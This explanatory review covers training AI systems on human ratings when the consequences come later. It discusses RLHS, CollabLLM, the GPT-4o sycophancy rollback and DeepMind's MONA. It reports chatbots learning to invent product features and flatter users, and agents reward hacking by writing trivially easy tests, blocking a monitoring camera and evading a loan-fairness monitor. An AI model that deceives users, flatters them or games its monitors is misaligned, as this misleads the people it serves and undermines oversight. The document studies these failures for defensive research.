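Here V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, correct or not. The learner fits r and V together, so the false belief appears as a high V at the left edge, and r still describes what the rater wants. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted r matches the rater's goals if a reward function can express those goals and she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. The method also recovers a suitable r from raters who judge by partial return.

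However, r doesn't include a forecast, so the agent can no longer choose greedily and has to plan for itself. This is worthwhile only if its model of the environment is better than the rater's. For example, a chess rater may prefer segments in which the agent captures the opponent's queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. A greedy agent trained on her preferences takes the queen even when that loses the game. An agent that has separated her goal from her forecast can work out that it shouldn't take the queen in those positions.

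## Language models: where immediate ratings miss later consequences

A chatbot can affect its own rating by changing the consequences a user expects. If a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, she expects to be happy with it and rates the assistant highly. Her rating takes the expected consequences into account, but her expectations came from the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising people's expectations, so it learns to exaggerate advantages and leave out drawbacks.

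A chat rating can also miss later consequences when the reply is honest. The user may be unable to foresee what the reply will lead to, may not think about it, or may want something else at that moment, such as reassurance. These failures need different remedies, so it matters which of them occurred in each study.

### Ratings before and after a purchase

In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges a conversation as soon as it ends. In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the user first acts on the advice and a language model simulates the outcome, and then the rater judges. The simulator may make mistakes, but as long as it doesn't read the chatbot's advice, the chatbot can't make a bad purchase turn out well in the simulation by praising it.

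The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Suppose she correctly judges everything that happens up to N steps after each of two conversations. The part she hasn't seen can change the difference between them by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 at N = 0 and about 0.05 at N = 50.

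Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a shop offers three products, and the chatbot has a list of their prices and features, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer needs one feature and wants to pay as little as possible. Her real utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks that feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores about 0.77.

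A larger language model played the customers and chose which of two shops had served it better. In one condition it chose right after deciding what to buy, and in the other it was first told whether the product met the requirement. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot, trained with either DPO or PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction straight after the chat | Real utility |
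|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight judgements, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate judgements, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight judgements, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 implies that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements recommended a $1,010 set as 8K, although its product list gave no resolution for that set. The chatbot trained on hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

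Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
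|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. A greedy learner needs only a correct ranking, but these ratings didn't provide one. People knew what they needed but had to rely on the chatbot to tell them which product had it, so their ratings depended on the reply being honest, and that condition failed. First ratings correlated with real utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not significantly for the other (p = 0.47).

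The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is also some evidence that the first ratings included a forecast, because people who had rated only the chatbot's manner would have had less reason to change their ratings after learning about the product.

The purchases were imaginary, and the chatbots had learned from a language model's judgements instead of people's. Liang and colleagues tested this substitution by asking 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The model's judgements matched the majority's every time, but ten scenarios are too few to reveal occasional disagreements.

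Training on hindsight and training on immediate judgements also had different effects outside shopping. On HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise made-up information, a Llama-3-8B chatbot judged 57% of question-answering items correctly before either kind of training, 50% after training on immediate judgements and 58% after training on hindsight.

The method still left a loophole, because a rater who sees the outcome of a choice may not learn about the alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot told her only about a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. She was satisfied because the simulated outcome covered only the product she had bought.

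### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Even an honest reply can be hard to rate before the conversation continues. A chatbot that lacks the information for a good answer may do best to ask a question, but the rater can't know how the user will answer or how the chatbot will use that answer. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, made this argument early on and proposed comparing whole conversations.

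One experiment paired a simulated teacher with a simulated student who might, for example, learn better from discussion than from lectures. Some teachers learned from comparisons of single replies, in which the judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Others learned from comparisons of finished conversations. Among teachers with 3 billion parameters, the final judge preferred the best conversation-trained teacher to the reply-trained one in 95% of comparisons, compared with 72% for a smaller model.

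Telling the judge to look ahead wasn't enough. In another version, the researchers continued the conversation from both replies and showed the judge how each one ended. Teachers trained this way did no better than those whose judge had to imagine the rest, winning 48.5% of comparisons against them. Shani and colleagues suggest that such judgements become inaccurate as the teacher's policy changes. The corridor's trainer had the same problem with the door and the hatch, because an action's value depends on what the learner will do next. The experiment shows that replies are hard to judge in isolation, but it doesn't measure how well people judge them, because all the judges were language models.

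Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that rewarding only the next reply makes assistants passive. Asked for an article, such an assistant writes one immediately, without finding out what the user wants. Wu and colleagues instead give each reply the score

E[R*(whole conversation) | conversation so far, reply].

A second language model plays the user for a few more turns, and R* then adds up task success, another model's rating of how well the assistant engaged with the user, and a penalty for length. This sum estimates the reply's action value. The assistant can choose the reply with the highest score, as TAMER would, but the forecast comes from a simulator instead of a human trainer.

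Wu and colleagues used this score to train Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. The simulated user's goal was to reproduce one of 100 articles, write one of 600 programs, or solve one of 200 difficult mathematics problems. The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM that continued training with DPO on fresh simulated conversations.

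| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs passing their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement while writing articles, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the better of the two comparison models. The absolute gains were about 2 to 4 points. The much larger gain in engagement is less surprising, since the training reward included a model's rating of engagement.

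On the article task, they also trained versions that scored only the immediate reply, and these did worse. An example from the programming task suggests why. The user asked for a function to split a text file into words, without saying how to treat capitals or common words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a complete program that guessed the answers. When the simulated conversation continued for two or three turns, a reply that first asked the user about these choices scored much higher. Nothing in the complete program was dishonest, so the immediate judge's mistake came from not knowing the consequences.

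In the user study, 201 people wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and spent 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original model fell during turns six to nine, while CollabLLM's rose. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". These ratings cover a longer period than a single reply, but users still gave them before anyone else had read the document.

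CollabLLM's training also made it less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate set of questions, it directly answered 72% of the clear ones, compared with 90% for the original model, although it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. Some people in the user study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

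In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

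A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of the company's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday.

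Users who pressed thumbs-up may have accurately reported that they liked a reply. But people can like a reply that doesn't benefit them, and OpenAI trained on whether they liked it. The episode is evidence from a system with about 500 million weekly users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

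Experiments support the link between flattery and approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than a less flattering one's and were 13% more inclined to use the flattering one again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a strongly flattering assistant higher on respect than an objective one (4.47 compared with 3.66).

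Some effects of flattery would be hard for anyone to notice while rating a reply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of three kinds of chatbot for three weeks or had no chatbot. The researchers compared how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family with how inclined they were to seek it from AI. On a seven-point scale, the average gap was 0.37 points smaller among people with a flattering chatbot than among those with a neutral one. This shift was more closely tied to feeling understood than to becoming more certain. Users might not want this result even if they welcomed each reply.

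### Asking the same people again later

The most direct test is to ask people to rate a reply twice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompted users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended and again when they opened an email on a similar subject, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

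Trust ratings fell in 32 of the 71 conversations and rose in 8. The average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings fell in 20 conversations and rose in 3, but that change wasn't statistically significant. Neither were the changes in relevance, clarity and harmfulness. The result for trust is weak evidence because it was one of five measures and only eight people took part.

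The participants' explanations are more useful, because they point to different failures:

- One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. The reply was false and she had believed it.
- Another followed a recipe that had looked useful and found parts of it confusing. She couldn't have known this until she tried to cook it. (This conversation wasn't among those she rated.)
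- The same person noticed, after answering the survey repeatedly, how often chatbots agreed with her, and became more critical. She could have noticed this at the time, so attention seems to have been the problem.

Someone else raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject, so a later judgement need not be harsher.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a much larger set of ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a language model to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing every message the user sends to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

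Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. When users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, approval was well below average. Some had sent a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, and most still held the belief.

This comparison shows that a later rating corrects an earlier one only if the person has discovered what went wrong. The low ratings after regretted actions partly result from the method, though, because the researchers often used the regret to identify those cases. The study also compares different conversations and has no second rating from the same user.

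Users' apparent preference for harmful replies didn't carry over to a reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested on 360 prompts designed to invite such harm. Choosing the replies the model scored highest didn't make harmful ones much more common, but it didn't make them much less common either.

Immediate approval can also accompany later benefit. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change their beliefs about a breakup gave it 7.92 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. A control group that only completed surveys gave their app 5.80. A week later, 56% of those who responded in the chatbot group said the session had given them a sudden insight, compared with 23% in the control group, and the study found a lasting reduction in distress. Approval and benefit were both higher in the chatbot group, but this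 doesn't show that the people who gave the highest ratings benefited most.

Users' opinions of a system can also improve with use. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more competent over successive sessions, whether or not it personalised its replies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a writing tool that people found more useful after learning to adapt it than when they were first enthusiastic about it. An early rating can therefore be too low because the user doesn't yet know how to use the system well.

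### How far the problem extends

A defender of training on immediate human reward can reply that chat users are in an unusually poor position to predict consequences. Kermitbot's trainers could see the whole maze and had steered the robot to the water themselves. The robot couldn't mislead them about where the water was. A chat user often asks a question because she doesn't know the answer, and she may have only the chatbot's word for what will happen if she follows its advice. The chat studies therefore don't show that trainers misjudge familiar physical tasks.

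The defender can add that users aren't asked for a forecast when they click a thumbs-up button. In the delivery-van experiments, the wording of the question changed how people compared routes, so chat users might also look further ahead if asked. That could help when users are inattentive, and perhaps when they want reassurance. It wouldn't have helped the shoppers, whose forecasts were wrong because the chatbot had misinformed them.

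Simulated hindsight worked less well when Liang and colleagues had the small chatbot's own model simulate outcomes. Real utility under PPO was then 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. Both are far better than −0.71, but purchases in the shopping task could be checked against a list of features, which doesn't exist for advice about a marriage or a career. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

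A simulator's mistakes can also teach the assistant bad habits. If CollabLLM's simulated users answer questions more patiently than real people do, the assistant will learn to ask too many. Waiting for real outcomes would avoid this, but it takes days or years, many users never learn what their decision led to, and rewarding an AI system for outcomes has its own safety risks.

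## Training on far-sighted approval instead of outcomes

An agent rewarded for outcomes can gain by interfering with whatever measures them. If an overseer, meaning the person or system that rates the agent, can predict which actions are likely to be useful, the agent can instead learn from ratings she gives before seeing the outcome, and it needs no reward for what happens later. The literature calls these ratings "non-myopic approval", and this section calls them far-sighted approval. Keeping the agent myopic is then a safety measure, because an agent that ignores later rewards has no incentive to set them up in its own favour.

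### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. TAMER chooses in the same way, but it predicts a key press made within about a second, while Christiano had in mind the answer a person might give after a few hours of thought.

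The alternative was a goal-directed agent, which looks for any action that leads to a specified outcome. If its designers specify that outcome even slightly wrong, a capable agent works against them and has a reason to hide the problem. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail less severely. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent does half-hearted work, and she will probably notice.

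The drawback is that the agent's decisions are limited by whichever is less capable, the agent or its overseer. In chess, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best. Christiano proposed addressing this by starting with simple agents and overseers and improving both together.

The sizes of the ratings also matter, because the agent may be unsure how the overseer will rate an action. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, with an overseer who knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose she instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, and rates crossing 1 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99,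 but that is now lower than the detour's rating, so the agent takes the detour.

### Who should do the predicting

In a 2020 forum debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that myopic training leaves the hardest part of the work to the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give the action a reward of 0 at first and wait for the response, and the learning algorithm will credit any later reward to the decision to send the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Ngo thought this would be especially difficult with agents that find new strategies, because nobody knows what their individual actions are worth.

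Ngo also pointed out that perfect approval can be turned into a reward. If the approval score M(s, a) equals the optimal action value, then

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

In the corridor, with γ = 1, this gives −3 − (−2) = −1 for stepping forward and −5 − (−4) = −1 for stepping back, the same as the original task rewards. So an overseer who can give perfect approval can also give a perfect reward, and a far-sighted agent could learn the same behaviour from it.

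A defender of myopic training replied that somebody has to predict the consequences of a decision, since nobody can wait a hundred years before giving feedback on it. If the agent predicts them, people have to trust it to choose actions by what they consider good. The defender preferred to have the overseer predict them, perhaps with help from AI. Converting the overseer's approval into a reward would only make the agent work out again which actions deserve credit, even though she has already told it.

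The defender's main argument was that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, but a person rating its actions would not have approved.

Ngo doubted that approval would remain so harmless once it was good enough to train a capable agent. An overseer who approves of whatever she expects to produce more berries will also approve of the agent gaining resources or power, if she correctly expects that to produce more berries. The defender replied that the overseer would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries.

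By the end, Ngo and the defender broadly agreed that they differed over whether people can rate actions without estimating how good the consequences will be. The defender thought that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, while Ngo thought that people naturally judge by outcomes. The studies of trainers don't settle this, because most of those trainers already knew the route and could approve of a step without considering where it led.

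The defender had also suggested letting the overseer watch a whole episode before rating the agent's actions. Ngo replied that this would bring back the incentive to manipulate her. If a series of actions leads her to believe the final state is wonderful, she will approve of every action in the series, and the agent will learn all of them.

### What MONA maximises

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent learns to choose

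π(s) = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)],

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Approval takes the place of the discounted value of the next state in the formula for Q. In the corridor, both steps have an immediate reward of −1. An overseer who adds −2 for forward and −4 for back gives totals of −3 and −5, the Q* values, so the agent walks to the goal although no later reward enters its training.

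The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step when it requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. For example, covering a sensor may bring no reward until the agent does something the sensor would have detected. Kermitbot's pacing is a milder case, since stepping back helps the robot only because it can then be praised for stepping forward again.

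Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which parts of the future the agent has an incentive to influence. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by setting that quantity directly. When it chooses its action at step i,

- an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end;
- a MONA agent has one over the state, the immediate reward and the approval at step i, and over nothing later.

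The proof uses a diagram of which quantities affect which others, and in MONA's diagram no later state or reward affects the total that the agent maximises at step i. This is why the approval must not depend on observed outcomes. If the overseer looked at the next state before rating the action, that state would affect the agent's reward, and the agent would again have an incentive to influence it.

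The theorem concerns what the training rewards, which may differ from what the trained agent does. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. A MONA agent could similarly follow multi-step plans, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a stable "character" might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. Both sides of the 2020 debate agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking.

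A later update, *MONA three month later*, lists "Isn't this just RLHF?" among the common questions. MONA does resemble RLHF, because developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies already ignore what happens later in the conversation. The difference matters when an agent takes many steps, such as running programs or browsing websites, because ordinary training would pass the final reward back to all of them.

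### An agent that writes its own tests

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model received a programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

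An agent can cheat by writing correct tests that are too easy. If a program must decide whether a number is prime, the agent can test it only on prime numbers. All ten tests are then correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. Both methods used the same scores, but in ordinary training the program's score also counted towards the decision about which tests to write. In MONA, each step was trained only on its own score.

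The ordinary agents earned higher measured reward but did worse on good tests the researchers had held back. They had learned to write tests with little variety and programs that exploited those tests. The MONA agents also tried such strategies during training but did not learn them. Their lower measured reward is expected, since MONA doesn't maximise total reward.

The approval in this experiment was far from complete, because nothing rewarded the MONA agent for covering the whole problem. The agent had no incentive either to write varied tests or to avoid them, so its success probably depended partly on the model's existing habits. Those habits were slightly artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They did this to leave room for improvement, since the model already coded well, and they believe it affected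 the model's learning in subtle ways.

### Noisy approval in a grid world

A second experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. The agent pushes boxes towards a hole on a small grid and gets a reward of 1 for each box that falls in, minus 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second box. The reward for that box equals the penalty for 100 steps, so any agent that looks far enough ahead gets a higher total reward by blocking the camera.

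Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the value of each state under a policy that behaves as intended. Under that policy the second box never arrives, so a step towards blocking the camera counts as wasted time. The fully myopic agent delivered one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

The horizon here was a fixed number of steps. A discount factor shrinks later rewards gradually, but with a fixed horizon of ten steps, a reward 20 steps away has no direct effect. It can still affect the agent's behavior indirectly, because the agent's next few actions also depend on what it will be able to see from there.

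The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poorer foresight. As the noise increased, agents with very short horizons failed to finish the task more often, and agents needed to look further ahead to do well. Small errors can have this effect because, without discounting, a step in the wrong direction leaves the agent only 0.02 worse off than a step in the right one. Errors a little above 0.01 can therefore cause the wrong step to be rated higher. A longer horizon helps because the agent sees more of the real reward and relies less on the overseer.

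Even with a lot of noise, agents trained with some intermediate horizon still performed well without blocking the camera. But the researchers could find that horizon only because they knew what cheating looked like in this grid. A designer who can't recognise the cheating would not know when the horizon was too long.

### How much the approval may depend on outcomes

In a third experiment, agents made decisions on loan applications, with a monitor intended to keep those decisions from depending on the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training still produced an agent whose decisions depended on nationality, but MONA did not. When Farquhar and colleagues instead computed the approval from simulated outcomes, by having a fixed copy of a model finish each case and scoring the result, the agent's decisions depended on nationality again, even though the agent was still myopic.

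They describe six ways to construct approval, which the table gives in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer decides on her approval | Main limitation or risk |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | The agent can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does | The agent can't learn plans whose point she can't see |
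| She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a trick to succeed without telling her it is a trick |
| She finishes the task herself, for real or in a simulator, and uses the result | She may complete the agent's trick without realising |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
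| She lets the agent finish for real and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

The safest method has the drawback seen in the corridor with the side door, where the agent never learned the shorter route because its trainer judged its actions by her own habits. The second method is to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced or carried out. They also had this method in mind for the scores in their coding experiment.

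An overseer could take a long time to evaluate a single action, even organising a tournament or commissioning a research project before she rates it. She can also ask the agent to explain its choice, although this gives it another opportunity to mislead her.

### Good moves that nobody would approve

In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts. After the game they understood that "Move 37" had been brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer could have predicted how useful it would be.

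A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer, as the agent in the corridor outperformed a trainer who often stepped back. But it can't learn a strategy whose advantages the overseer doesn't recognise at any step.

In Go, giving up strategies that nobody understands is a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward may be wrong, such a strategy could be an excellent discovery or a way to exploit the error, and people may not be able to tell which. Training with MONA gives up both kinds. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged this not worthwhile for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that the monitor misses survives.

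MONA also doesn't protect against a single action that misleads the rater. A chatbot can win approval with one flattering reply, without planning ahead. In the coding experiment, the agent could still have cheated in its second step by writing a program that recognised the expected inputs and returned stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect if the designer makes each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They don't know how small the steps would need to be for a very capable agent. Very short steps also make the agent depend more on the overseer's foresight, because more of each plan's benefit comes after the step she is rating.

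### The disagreement over hindsight

RLHS seems to contradict Farquhar and colleagues' advice about when to collect ratings. Liang and colleagues have the rater see a simulated outcome before giving a rating, while Farquhar and colleagues insist that the overseer give it earlier.

MONA and hindsight feedback each address a failure that the other does not. MONA would not stop an AI shop assistant from being rewarded for inventing a television feature, because the lie takes only one step and the customer approves of it immediately. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight is intended for this problem, but they would rather solve it by improving the overseer's judgement, for instance with AI tools for checking replies. They worry that feedback based on outcomes will teach more capable agents to manipulate those outcomes.

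Better tools could have helped the shoppers, because someone could have checked the true product list. Such tools would help less when nobody yet knows the relevant fact, such as whether a recipe will work in a particular kitchen. In those cases, trainers must base rewards on either a forecast that may be wrong or an outcome that the agent may have influenced.

The two sets of experiments also differ in how good their outcome measure was. In the shopping task, whether the product had the required feature was close to what the customer cared about, so seeing it improved the ratings. In the loan task, the score was higher for the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent, so approval based on that score reinforced the behaviour in the agent. Hindsight therefore makes most sense where designers trust the measure and the agent can't easily tamper with it. Even in a simple shop, a measure can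 leave something out, as with the dishwasher customer who never heard about the cheaper model.

### Learning the overseer's approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer could supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with a learned estimate. One model predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of cheating, and the approval given to the agent was the difference between the two.

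| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team had released, and only the last is a new result. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes its poor performance to too little training. An agent that seldom completes the task has also had little chance to discover how to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second model also needed examples of cheating to learn from, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the cheating.

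### Can AI judges supply the foresight?

If people can't rate every step of a long task, developers could ask another AI system to do it. The coding experiment already used a language model to approve the tests, but checking whether a test is correct requires little foresight compared with judging a research plan.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. A model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

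Baig and colleagues found that the leading models chose the researchers' preferred proposal in about 41% to 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error for each model was about ten points either way, so almost none clearly did better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

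In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. More effort might improve the judgements of both. The researchers found the task difficult too. Their estimated agreement before the discussions was only 53%, so an overseer who relied on one expert's first impression would often have received the opposite advice from another.

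TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. For MONA, that agreement is useful in itself, because a judge that stands in for the overseer should approve of what she would approve of after careful thought. But the agreement does not show whether her approval predicts what works.

*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that. AI agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and forecast the results, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, so the agents had some foresight. But they were not measurably more accurate than the forecasts of a judge that used the same model without the agents' reading and searching. This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes that more research will improve her approval judgments, although small experiments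 are much easier to check than the long plans she would most need help with.
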